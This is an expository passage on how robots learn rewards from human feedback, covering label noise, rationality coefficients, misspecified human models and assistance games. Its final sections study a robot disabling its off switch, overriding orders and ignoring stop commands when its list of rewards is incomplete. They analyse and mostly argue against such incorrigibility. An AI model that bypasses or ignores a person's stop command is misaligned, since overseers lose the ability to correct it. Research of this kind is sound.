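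The researchers had GVL score each pair of runs ten times and kept scores that agreed with the person's choice between the two. They then used the worse run, with its scores, as the example, so one human comparison could provide a detailed example of bad behaviour without anyone scoring frames by hand. However, the examples came from the tasks in the test, so the gain may be smaller for a task with no recorded failures. Even if the 10% means ten percentage points, a model that started at 0.62 on tool use would still get more than a quarter of the pairs wrong.

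Artificial failures might be a cheaper substitute for real ones, but the evidence is mixed. Training with them reduced the smaller RoboReward model's overall error from 1.450 to 0.845, but the same process generated many of the benchmark's failures. On RoboArena's real runs, the error was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. The training data already included thousands of RoboArena runs, which may be why the artificial failures didn't help there. Robometer's results suggest that real failures help, although the comparisons helped more on new scenes.

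GVL used GPT-5 in this test and still did poorly on tool use, so the accidents that vision-language models have already seen on the web don't seem to be enough to replace collecting bad data. Tian and colleagues also argue against three other alternatives, but they don't test them experimentally.

#### Better uncertainty estimates

If a reward model could flag its unreliable scores, a person could judge just those runs. But it is hard to calibrate the model to do this without examples of failed runs. Suppose an engineer uses 19 good runs to set a pass mark that 90% of new good runs should reach. This limits how often the robot rejects a good run. But if bad runs score just as highly, 90% of them will pass too, and the engineer can't detect this from the 19 good runs.

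Tian and colleagues are right that calibration needs some bad examples. Uncertainty can still help the robot choose which runs a person should check, so it would need fewer labels.

#### Richer sensing

Force and touch sensors could detect things that a camera misses. Tian and colleagues argue that missing sensors can't fully explain the models' mistakes, because people recognised these failures without them. This argument is convincing for the lid, because the collision was visible.

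It is a less convincing reason to rely on video near people. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or how firmly the robot is gripping an object. A force sensor might register a light bump against someone's sleeve that the camera misses. But its reading doesn't show whether the person minded, and it also registers a force when someone takes the mug from the gripper.

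#### Written rules

An engineer could instead write a rule that a program can check. For example, the mug must always stay at least 15 cm from the person. If d(t) is its distance at time t, then

safety margin = the smallest value of d(t) − 15 cm during the run

If the distances are 40, 25, 12 and 30 cm, the average is about 27 cm but the margin is −3 cm, so the run fails. Unlike in a progress score, getting closer to the destination can't make up for the moment at 12 cm.

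This rule is the strongest of the three alternatives for contact and distance because it needs no training on failures. But it needs accurate tracking of the person's hands, and someone has to choose the 15 cm distance. Tian and colleagues note that rules have been hard to extend to the full variety of real situations, and suggest combining such rules with learned rewards.

### Which labels to leave to the model

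A pretrained reward model is most useful for judging visible results that everyone would describe the same way, such as whether the gripper has the right object or the mug is on the table. It can also find relevant pieces of old, unlabelled recordings. When Liang and colleagues used Robometer for this, policies trained on the selected pieces succeeded 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative method. Selecting the wrong pieces wastes some training time but doesn't directly put anyone at risk. The owner should still check some of the runs that the model marks as successful, because a policy that practises using the model's scores may learn to repeat failures that were scored as successes.

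People should still label contact, distance and comfort. Sensors can measure the force of a bump or the gap between a mug and an elbow, but a person has to decide what is acceptable. More failure data wouldn't settle that, because two people can reasonably disagree about the same video. If they do, a model that gives the video a single score will be wrong for at least one of them.

It would therefore make sense to use the model to filter out failed deliveries before asking the owner to compare clips. If the owner will answer ten questions, all ten can then compare runs that deliver the coffee but differ in how close the cup passes or how far it tilts. None of these studies tested this. Some failed runs could also teach the robot about comfort, so the filter should let a few through.

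## Allowing for mistaken answers and wrong assumptions about the person

People who know how they want their coffee carried will still sometimes press the wrong button or mix up the two clips. More answers make up for random mistakes like these, though this requires the extra questions worked out earlier. But if the robot's assumptions about the person are wrong, a problem called *misspecification*, more answers can make it more confident in the wrong reward.

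Suppose the robot is choosing between two rewards, one that prioritises the mug's distance from the person and one that prioritises its distance from the laptop. The robot assumes that people pick the clip their own reward favours 70% of the time. This person cares more about the mug's distance from themselves. In the first case, they make random mistakes 30% of the time, as the robot assumes. In the second, the camera angle hides the gap between the mug and their elbow, so they judge mostly by the laptop and pick the clip their own reward favours only 45% of the time.

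| Answers so far | Belief in the right reward, random mistakes | Belief in the right reward, hidden gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.16 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.0002 |

Each right answer multiplies the odds on the right reward by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each wrong answer divides them by the same factor. With random mistakes, 14 of the first 20 answers are right, which gives odds of 2.33⁸, or about 880 to 1. With the hidden gap, only nine are right, and each later batch of answers lowers the odds on the right reward further.

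### Setting the rationality coefficient

The rationality coefficient β determines how much weight the robot gives each answer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low.

For example, in the mug task, suppose a demonstration has left the robot 90% sure that the person comes first. The robot then asks for one comparison between trajectory A, which gives the person more room and is the right answer, and trajectory B, which gives the laptop more room. The two candidate rewards are the most extreme of the original four, so each scores its own trajectory 0.44 higher than the other.

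| β the robot assumes | Belief after the right answer | Belief after a slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.001 |

A right answer can raise the belief by at most 0.10, whatever β is. At a β of 20, one mistaken answer undoes everything the robot learned from the demonstration. The main drawback of a low β is that the robot learns more slowly. Starting from an even belief, it needs five right answers in a row to reach 90% if β is 1, but only one if β is 5.

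An engineer can also limit the damage by assuming that a small share ε of answers are simply reversed, however easy the question:

P(A preferred) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(−β [R(A) − R(B)]))

With ε at 5%, the belief in the bottom right of the table would be 0.32 instead of 0.001.

Ghosal and colleagues tested demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops in small simulated grid worlds with 1,000 candidate rewards. When the simulated person was much less reliable than the usual default β of 1 implied, the robot learned much better with a β fitted to that person. They also offer a proof that a low β is safe with someone who never errs, because the true reward then fits the answers at least as well as any other. In the mug task, the true reward doesn't always fit best. Someone with weights of 0.67 and 0.33 who never erred would always pick A, but at a β of 5 the weights 0.94 and 0.06 make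 that answer more likely than the true weights do (0.90 against 0.70). A low β is still safe in this example, because both rewards lead to the same route.

#### Estimating it for one person

To estimate β, the robot can ask questions to which it already knows the answer. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a reward to pretend they held, collected their feedback, and chose the β that made the feedback most likely. For the mug, the robot might say "imagine you care only about the laptop" and show ten pairs that differ by 0.44 in reward. The best estimate is then

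β = ln(right answers / wrong answers) / 0.44

Eight right answers out of ten give a β of about 3.2, nine give 5, and ten give no finite value. Ten questions make a rough test, since someone who is right 80% of the time will get at least nine right on 38% of attempts. A value somewhat below the estimate would therefore be sensible.

In a study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues used slippery controls to make demonstrations hard. Fitting β helped the robot learn from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot chose between the two kinds of feedback. The study was very small and used a grid world, and people may judge an assigned preference more consistently than one they are still working out.

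Setting β low as a precaution can make the robot choose worse questions when it also decides which format to use. In one simulation, comparisons were very reliable and demonstrations almost random, but the robot assumed a β of 1 for both, so it underrated the comparisons and chose its questions badly. When both formats were equally reliable, demonstrations carried more information at high β and comparisons carried more at low β. This is because a poor demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge number of trajectories, many of which reveal little about the reward, whereas the robot can choose two clips that distinguish between candidate rewards. The earlier suggestion to begin with a demonstration therefore suits people who can control the arm well, and others should probably start with comparisons.

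### Correcting and filtering doubtful labels

With a neural reward model, engineers often adjust the training instead of maintaining a belief. If they know that people reverse a share ε of their answers, they can use a corrected loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version used for language models:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(answer as given) − ε × loss(answer reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

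Suppose the error rate ε is 0.2, and the loss is a for the correct answer and b for its opposite. A correct label contributes (0.8a − 0.2b)/0.6 and a reversed label contributes (0.8b − 0.2a)/0.6. Since 80% of labels are correct and 20% are reversed, the average contribution is exactly a, so the mistakes cancel out over many answers. As ε approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero and the correction magnifies random variation. According to the guide, most real error rates are between 5% and 20%.

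Labels from real people can look far worse. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human comparisons against the benchmark's own reward for a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. In two datasets, 60% and 55% of the answers contradicted the reward. Random mistakes can't explain 60% unless the samples were small, because even tossing a coin would contradict the reward only half the time. People were more likely judging the clips by something that the reward doesn't measure, although the paper calls the disagreement noise.

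The paper also reports simulated tasks with a four-legged robot in which labels were reversed at random. All the preference-based methods did worse as the share of reversed labels approached 50%, and the paper's own method lost much of its lead. These results show the effect of random mistakes, which may differ from what happened with the pen.

Much of the earlier work on mistaken labels relied on simulated people. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, provided artificial teachers that were irrational in several ways, so that researchers could compare methods cheaply. Newer methods are designed to depend less on any single label. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) learn a summary of all the preferred clips, which a few mislabelled clips should change only a little, and reward behaviour for resembling it. Across several error rates, their method gave more stable results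 than the alternatives and significant improvements overall (p < 0.01). But if people consistently preferred clips for a reason unrelated to the task, the summary would include that reason too.

Other methods address disagreement between labellers. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains a reward model with several specialised parts, so that conflicting labels from crowds and language models needn't all fit one pattern. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers feedback from several experts, which the learner may trust, ignore or reverse. Reversing makes sense mathematically, since someone who is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 80% of the time. But it would be risky in a home, where a person who keeps contradicting the rest of the household may just want something different.

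A simpler method is to filter the answers. If the reward model gives an answer only a 2% chance, training can skip it or give it less weight. But when the robot is confident and wrong, the answers that could correct it look just like mistakes. For example, if someone finally objects to the mug passing close to their elbow, training might filter out the objection.

It is safer for the robot to ask again. If a person is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two matching answers are right with odds of 0.64 to 0.04, or 94% of the time. Repeating a question also helps to distinguish mistaken answers from wrong assumptions about the person. Answers that change suggest random mistakes, while the same surprising answer three times suggests that the robot's assumptions are wrong.

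### Short-sighted and biased choosers

People make some mistakes predictably. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated such biases by changing how an artificial person plans. A short-sighted planner discounts the future too heavily, an optimistic one overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and others exaggerate losses or their own control over events.

Suppose someone guiding the arm can take a short route, which loses 1 point for effort and then passes close to the laptop, or a long route, which loses 3 points for effort and avoids it. Passing close loses a further 4 points if they mind, and nothing if they don't. A far-sighted person who minds takes the long route, because it scores −3 and the short one scores −5. A short-sighted person who minds, but gives later penalties only a quarter of their weight, scores the long route at −3 and the short one at −2, so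 they usually take the short route.

The table shows what the robot would conclude from three demonstrations of the short route, starting from an even belief.

| What the robot assumes | Belief that the person minds |
|---|---|
| Far-sighted, β = 1 | 0.002 |
| Far-sighted, β = 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Short-sighted, β = 1 | 0.36 |
| Nothing, so it ignores the demonstrations | 0.50 |

Under the usual assumption, the robot would have done better to ignore the person. Chan and colleagues found that the same can happen in their simulations. They also found that assuming the right type of bias helped even when the assumed strength was slightly wrong.

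A robot can learn more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour if it knows the bias. In one driving example, a rational driver takes the same course whether they prefer high or low speed, but a short-sighted driver stays in lane or starts to overtake depending on that preference, so the robot can infer it. In 20 small random planning problems, every type of bias except an exaggerated reaction to losses was more informative than rational behaviour at one or more strengths of the bias, given enough data. However, the simulated robot knew the bias exactly, and nobody knows the mixture of biases in a real person.

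A low β protects only crudely, as the second row of the table shows. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated biased people, fitting β reduced the harm from short-sightedness and from attention to extreme moments, but the robot often still did much worse than one with a correct model of the bias. Fitting β didn't help with optimism. The best β for an optimistic person varied with the reward they were pursuing, so a value estimated on one task didn't carry over to the next.

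### Options the person didn't have

To interpret a demonstration, the robot has to guess what else the person could have shown. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

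In the mug example, the robot could be wrong about the person's reach. Suppose a seated person wants the mug far away but can guide the arm only along routes that score 0.2 or 0.4 for distance, so they choose 0.4. The robot assumes they could also have shown a route that scores 0.8. It considers two possible rewards, one that adds a point for each unit of distance and one that subtracts a point, with β set to 5.

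| | If the robot knows the person's reach | If it assumes the 0.8 route was available |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 0.4 if they want distance | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Chance of 0.4 if they want the mug close | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Belief that they want distance, after one demonstration | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| The same, after five demonstrations | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The person did the best they could five times, and the robot learned the opposite of what they wanted.

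Some errors of this kind do no harm. Freedman and colleagues tried 24 cases of each of five types in simulated grids, and the median loss was zero for every type. The average loss was by far the highest when the robot's list included the best option but the person couldn't choose it, and the person also had options missing from the robot's list. If the person would make the same choice from either list, and the robot's list and the person's list are as likely to be swapped as not, the harmful and helpful cases cancel exactly on average.

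They also simulated a person who considered only trajectories that ended at the goal, a plausible habit because the word "goal" suggests an ending. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The best trajectory avoided all the lava without reaching the goal, but the person never considered it and gave a long demonstration that crossed lava. The robot inferred a very inaccurate reward from that demonstration.

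Comparisons mostly avoid this problem because both options are on the screen, but people can judge only what the clips show. In the example that opened this section, the robot had a measurement of the gap between the mug and the elbow, and wrongly treated each answer as a judgement about it. Filming from an angle that shows both gaps, or showing two views, would help. If that isn't possible, the robot can treat distance from the person as a feature the person wasn't attending to, with a rationality coefficient of zero, and learn only about the laptop from those answers.

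### A push the robot can't explain

A robot can also misinterpret people when they care about something that isn't on its list of features. For example, a worker might push the arm away because they need room to stand at the table. If the robot's only feature is the mug's distance from the laptop, and the push also moves the mug further from the laptop, the distance score might rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The standard update then raises the weight on that feature from 0.3 to 0.5. From then on, the robot keeps the mug further from the laptop, perhaps by moving it through the space where the worker wants to stand.

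Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed checking whether the push makes sense as an attempt to change a known feature. If the worker had wanted to protect the laptop, there would have been an easier way to do it. The robot calculates the smallest push u* that would have changed the feature by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

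estimated β = k / (2 × [‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²])

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and ‖u‖² is the squared strength of the push. The estimate is small when the person wastes effort.

If the worker pushes 3 units away from herself and, at right angles to that, 1 unit away from the laptop, the squared strength of her push is 9 + 1 = 10. Pushing 1 unit straight away from the laptop would have had the same effect on the feature, with a squared strength of 1. The difference is 9, so with three directions the estimate is 3/(2 × 9), or about 0.17. If someone protecting the laptop pushed 1 unit away from it and wobbled 0.2 units sideways, the difference would be 0.2² = 0.04, and the estimate would be 3/(2 × 0.04), or 37.5.

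The robot then needs to know what estimates to expect. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people push a seven-jointed arm while it carried a cup, and told them which feature to correct. They later hid features from the algorithm to see what estimates it produced for pushes it couldn't explain. Estimates were significantly higher when the algorithm had access to the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a hidden feature still noticeably changed what the robot learned about the known ones, so a robot that trusted every push would have learned things the participants didn't intend.

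In a simplified version of the method, the robot then multiplies the standard update by p, the probability that the push was about a feature it knows. Suppose an estimate as low as 0.17 followed 5% of the earlier pushes about the laptop and 45% of the earlier pushes about something else. If both kinds of push were equally likely beforehand, p is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1, so the laptop's weight rises only from 0.30 to 0.32. Bobu and colleagues report that the method reduced unintended learning when people pushed a real robot arm.

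Demonstrations allow a similar check. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, keep a joint belief over the reward and β. Suppose there are ten possible routes, and the person takes one that is mediocre whether or not the laptop matters. At a β of 5, that choice has probability 0.02 if the laptop matters and 0.01 if it doesn't. At a β of zero, it has probability 0.1 either way. If all four combinations start out equally likely, the probability that the laptop matters rises from 0.5 to only 0.52, compared with 0.67 if β were fixed at 5. The probability that β is zero rises from 0.5 to 0.87.

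The robot can take a low estimate of β as a sign that something is wrong and ask "what was that push for?" instead of just discounting the push. Asking would be especially useful because a low estimate has at least two explanations. The worker may care about something the robot doesn't know about, or she may have been trying to protect the laptop and pushed clumsily. Repeated pushes could also help distinguish the two, because a clumsy person's wasted effort should go in different directions, while someone who needs room to stand will keep pushing the same way.

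The check can also fail to detect that a feature is missing. If the laptop is right beside the worker, pushing the arm away from herself also protects the laptop efficiently, so the estimate will be high. According to the 2020 paper, this gets worse as the robot's list of possible rewards grows, because some reward on the list will fit almost any single push. Only more, and more varied, input can then show that no single reward explains it all.

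### How far behaviour determines a reward

Even with unlimited data, behaviour alone can't settle what someone wants. Only the product of β and the reward matters in the Boltzmann formula, so someone who wants the mug far away, with a β of 5, would give exactly the same answers as someone who wants it close but reliably picks the worse option, with a β of −5. The robot rules out the second person by assumption. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) recounts a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that this problem is general. When a learner tries to infer both the reward and the person's way of choosing from the same behaviour, guided only by a preference for simple explanations, some of the solutions available to it will always be badly wrong.

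The robot needs a model of the person, and that model will be at least slightly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a slight error matters and proves two results that seem to conflict.

The first result is negative. When actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount yet leads the robot to a badly wrong reward. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions. For example, if someone tilts the mug by 2.137 degrees at one moment, the constructed person departs slightly from the model for tilts of almost exactly 2.137 degrees and otherwise matches it. This hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but the robot estimates the reward from precisely those actions.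 Real people are unlikely to differ from the model at just the actions that happen to be recorded.

The second result bounds the error for better-behaved people:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's. If the person picks A with probability 0.9 and the model says 0.8, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. The number c describes how sharply the choices depend on the weights. With c at 1, the squared error averages at most 0.073, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.27 between the true and inferred weights. This is a modest error, since opposite weight vectors of length 1 are a distance of 2 apart. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. With c at 0.01, the bound is 7.3, which is uninformative because the squared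 error can't exceed 4.

The bound requires *strong log-concavity*, which roughly means that the probability of a choice must keep falling, and fast enough, as the weights move away from the values that best explain that choice. Hong and colleagues argue that this condition is often natural, since raising the reward for chocolate shouldn't make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla, but they also give a simple navigation task where it fails. In experiments with simulated biases, and with real people's demonstrations in a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the reward.

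The condition is hard to meet for the mug, though, because as stated it must hold for each individual choice. A comparison of two equally upright clips gives no information about the weight on uprightness, so c is zero in that direction. When the laptop is always beside the person, even the whole set of demonstrations has this problem.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that the bound assumes there is only one best reward, whereas most real problems have many equally good ones. They also reject distance between weights as a measure of error, because doubling a reward can move its weights a long way without changing any decision, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. They instead use a measure that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies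 in the same order, and use it to work out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate.

With the Boltzmann model, the error is tolerable only if the person behaves exactly as a noisily rational person would when pursuing some reward close to their real one. The table applies this condition to particular mistakes, assuming the robot has observed the person's behaviour completely.

| What the robot has wrong | Effect on the inferred reward |
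|---|---|
| The value of β | None on the ranking of policies |
| How much the person discounts the future | Can be large, however small the mistake |
| How actions change the scene | Can be large, however small the mistake |
| Small, arbitrary differences in behaviour | Can be large |

The first row, from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), applies to unlimited data, where a wrong β only rescales the reward. A high β is still dangerous when the robot has only a handful of answers, because it makes the robot overconfident in any mistaken ones. If the robot combines demonstrations with comparisons, a wrong β for one of them also changes their relative influence, so the error does more than rescale the reward.

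The row on discounting follows from a kind of reward that can't be inferred from behaviour. Suppose a reward gives 99 points for moving the mug into a particular spot and takes away 100 for moving it out one step later. If the person values the next step at 0.99 of the present one, the penalty is worth 99 and the two cancel, so neither affects their behaviour. If a planner wrongly uses a discount of 0.95, the penalty is worth only 95 and each visit has a net gain of 4 points. The planner might then send the mug through that spot for no reason. The hidden points can be of any size, so even a tiny error in the discount can produce a large net gain.

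Both papers show that a small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the learned reward. Hong and colleagues add that this error stays small if choices depend on the reward sharply and smoothly enough, and their experiments suggest that ordinary biases often have only a mild effect on the learned reward. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often real people and tasks meet those conditions.

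Skalse and Abate note that an engineer may avoid some of the bad cases by limiting which rewards the robot considers. A weighted sum of the mug's four features can't represent a bonus for entering one spot and a penalty for leaving it, so the discounting problem largely disappears. A neural reward model could represent both. But a limit is safe only if the remaining rewards include the person's real one, and these left out the worker's wish for room to stand. Adding a feature for standing room would fix that mistake, but every added feature also gives the robot another possible explanation for a clumsy push.

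## Acting while the person's intention is still uncertain

A robot often has to act before it knows what a person wants. Suppose a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee can take a shortcut past someone sitting at the table, or a detour around the far side. The shortcut is worth 2 points if she doesn't mind the mug passing close to her, and −10 if she does. The detour is worth 0 either way. The robot can also ask first, which subtracts 0.3 points for the interruption, and take the shortcut only if she agrees.

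If p is the probability that she minds, the averages are:

shortcut = 2 × (1 − p) − 10 × p

asking first = 2 × (1 − p) − 0.3

| Plan | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.8 | 1.88 | −1.6 |
| Ask first | 1.5 | 1.68 | 1.1 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is the best plan when p is between 0.03 and 0.85. Below that range, asking loses more points than it saves on average, so the robot takes the shortcut. Above it, the robot takes the detour. A robot that estimates p at 0.1 therefore asks, while one that estimates it at 0.01 takes the shortcut without asking. If the true chance is 0.3, the second robot loses 1.6 points per trip on average, whereas asking would have gained it 1.1.

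These figures assume that she always answers correctly. With p at 0.1, asking is worthwhile only if at least 75% of her answers are right. A robot that underestimates her reliability will therefore ask too little, as will one that is too sure of what she wants.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts such problems into a general form, now known as an *assistance game*. The person and the robot both act, and both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The robot starts with a belief over a family of possible reward functions and updates that belief from what the person does. The shortcut problem is an assistance game with two possible rewards.

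When a robot will act on what it learns from a demonstration, the person has a reason to teach instead of simply doing the task well. In one example, a person makes two office supplies as a demonstration, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, 0.02 more than one of each. But if the robot assumes she chooses as she would when working alone, it will take two staples as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will infer that she values them equally and make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

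Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that demonstrating a task as an expert would do it alone is not generally the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects exactly that. The risk in the mug example is that someone exaggerates the clearance to make a point and the robot takes the exaggeration literally.

They also proved that the best strategies depend only on the current scene and the robot's belief, so the planner doesn't need the full history. Planning over every belief the robot could hold is still very slow. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In their larger test problems, the computed strategies were for the person to teach and for the robot to interpret her actions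 as teaching.

#### When no single action can correct the robot

That interpretation can determine whether a person is able to correct the robot at all. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack. The goal is either to place both remaining blocks at the side or to place one at the side and one on top, in either order.

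Suppose she wants both at the side, but the robot gives that goal a probability of only 0.25. She puts her block at the side. A robot that interprets this literally reasons that someone with the first goal would always do so, and someone with the second goal would do so half the time. Its belief in the first goal rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still gives the right goal a probability below one half, so it puts its own block on top and builds the wrong thing. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have given the wrong goal a probability of one. If the robot starts by giving the wrong goal a probability above two-thirds, neither of her moves can stop it from building the wrong thing.

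A robot does better if it expects people to signal their goals deliberately. Someone with the second goal could have removed all doubt by putting her block on top, so the robot can conclude that a person who chooses the side has the first goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if each goal has its own signal and signalling has no downside.

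The proof assumes a perfectly rational person, and the only test, the block example, had no human participants. Real people may not intend their moves as signals. If the robot's 25% estimate is accurate and people with the second goal choose between the two moves at random, the literal robot builds the wrong structure 25% of the time and the signal-reading robot 37.5% of the time. The signal-reading robot is easier to correct, but it may respond to corrections that nobody intended.

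### The off-switch game

Stopping the robot is another way of telling it that its plan is wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would allow this. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can also announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off, or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

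Let U be the plan's value to her, which the robot doesn't know. If she always decides correctly, waiting beats the robot's next best choice by the smaller of two amounts:

P(U > 0) × average gain when U > 0

P(U < 0) × average loss when U < 0

For the shortcut with p at 0.1, these are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so waiting is worth an extra 1.0. With p at 0.01, the advantage of waiting falls to 0.1, which is less than the 0.3 penalty for an interruption. Without that penalty, the advantage can never be negative, so the robot has no reason to disable the switch. But if the robot is certain that she doesn't mind, it also gains nothing by keeping the switch.

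The robot must also treat her decision as evidence about U. If it models her as a random fault that stops the arm half the time, waiting is worth 0.4 and going ahead is worth 0.8, so it goes ahead.

People sometimes make the wrong decision. Suppose the person chooses between allowing the plan and switching the robot off according to the Bradley-Terry formula. At a β of 0.5, she allows a harmless shortcut 73% of the time and a harmful one less than 1% of the time. Waiting for her decision is worth 1.31, still more than the 0.8 from acting at once. At a β of 0.1, she allows 55% of harmless shortcuts and 27% of harmful ones. Waiting is worth only 0.72, so the robot would act without waiting for her decision.

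Sometimes a robot is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. But a robot that is certain about the reward will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result, that the robot must be uncertain to keep its off switch when the person is imperfectly rational. Uncertainty isn't always sufficient, as the case with β at 0.1 shows.

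Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this problem. If the robot assumes a 0.9 probability that a person will mind its direct route, it takes the detour every time and never learns that most people don't mind. In simulations of the off-switch game, robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when they had more actions to choose from.

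The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn what the person wants. If it had one, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Engineers can wire an emergency stop to cut power to the robot's arm, so the software cannot override it. The game is more relevant to gentler corrections, such as a spoken "stop" or a hand on the arm, which the software has to interpret.

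### Whether a robot should obey

A robot that treats orders as evidence of what a person wants will sometimes disobey them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared such a robot with one that follows every order. They proved that the first robot does at least as well on average if its model of the person is correct, and can do better if the person makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains from being able to disobey, although it also learns more slowly.

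For example, suppose someone has told the arm ten times to go around her laptop, and then tells it to go straight over. If nine in ten of her orders are right, the robot will treat the new one as a slip, which could save the laptop. But if she has closed the lid and stopped worrying about it, the robot is overriding a good order. If the two errors are equally bad, she would have to give the new order more than ten times before the robot followed it. The model treats her reward as fixed, which is unrealistic in a home.

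The robot can also be wrong about which features matter. Suppose three routes score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for distance from the person, and have the same scores for distance from the laptop. The person orders the robot to take the middle route because the 0.8 route passes over a glass of water, for which the robot has no feature. The 0.2 route or the 0.8 route will score at least as well as the middle one under any weights the robot considers, so the robot may never obey, even if she keeps repeating the order.

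Milli and colleagues report that a robot obeys less than it should when its reward model is missing features, while extra, irrelevant features make it more obedient. They suggest detecting missing features by checking whether the robot obeys its first order. A robot that acts on whichever reward best explains the orders so far should nearly always obey that one. If it refuses, a feature is probably missing, and the robot can respond by becoming more obedient.

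They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that engineers should err towards obedience for now. A robot arm carrying coffee near people could reasonably obey an order to stop moving or back away slowly without question, but check an order to hurry past someone. Wrongly obeying the first kind of order usually just delays the coffee, while wrongly obeying the second could burn the person with it.

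### When the true reward is not on the list

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises a more serious objection to relying on uncertainty. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) The robot's reason to accept being stopped depends on its starting belief and on the set of possible rewards it considers. Carey describes cases in which a mistake in that set leaves the robot with no reason to accept being stopped.

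In the shortcut example, if the programmer's list contains no reward under which the person minds the shortcut, p is zero and no evidence can raise it. When she says "stop", the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake. The same omission that led the robot to take the shortcut would then lead it to ignore her.

One response is to give the robot a longer list of features, as the results on obedience suggest. Another is to have it detect when none of its rewards explains her behaviour, using a check like the one described earlier for unexplained pushes. Both help, but they depend on software that could contain mistakes. Carey therefore recommends looking for designs in which obeying a stop command depends on fewer parts of the system, such as one small component that engineers can verify.

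*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority. It proves that no single reward total can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across a broad class of problems, including some where the robot can tamper with its own reward. For example, if a coffee-delivery robot uses a single total, a penalty of 100 for ignoring a stop command is outweighed by a wrongly learned gain of 101 for delivering the coffee. If accepting the stop has first priority, no gain from the delivery can outweigh it. The engineer still has to specify the higher-priority rewards correctly.

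Other conditions can fail even when the list of rewards is complete. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed. If she says "stop" because a child has run up behind the arm, out of view of its camera, the robot doesn't know what she has seen, and the second condition fails.

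Carey's objection seems right for a robot that can hurt someone. A robot that is uncertain about the reward has good reason to ask before taking the shortcut, but the stop command should work whatever the robot believes.

### Planning for the bad cases

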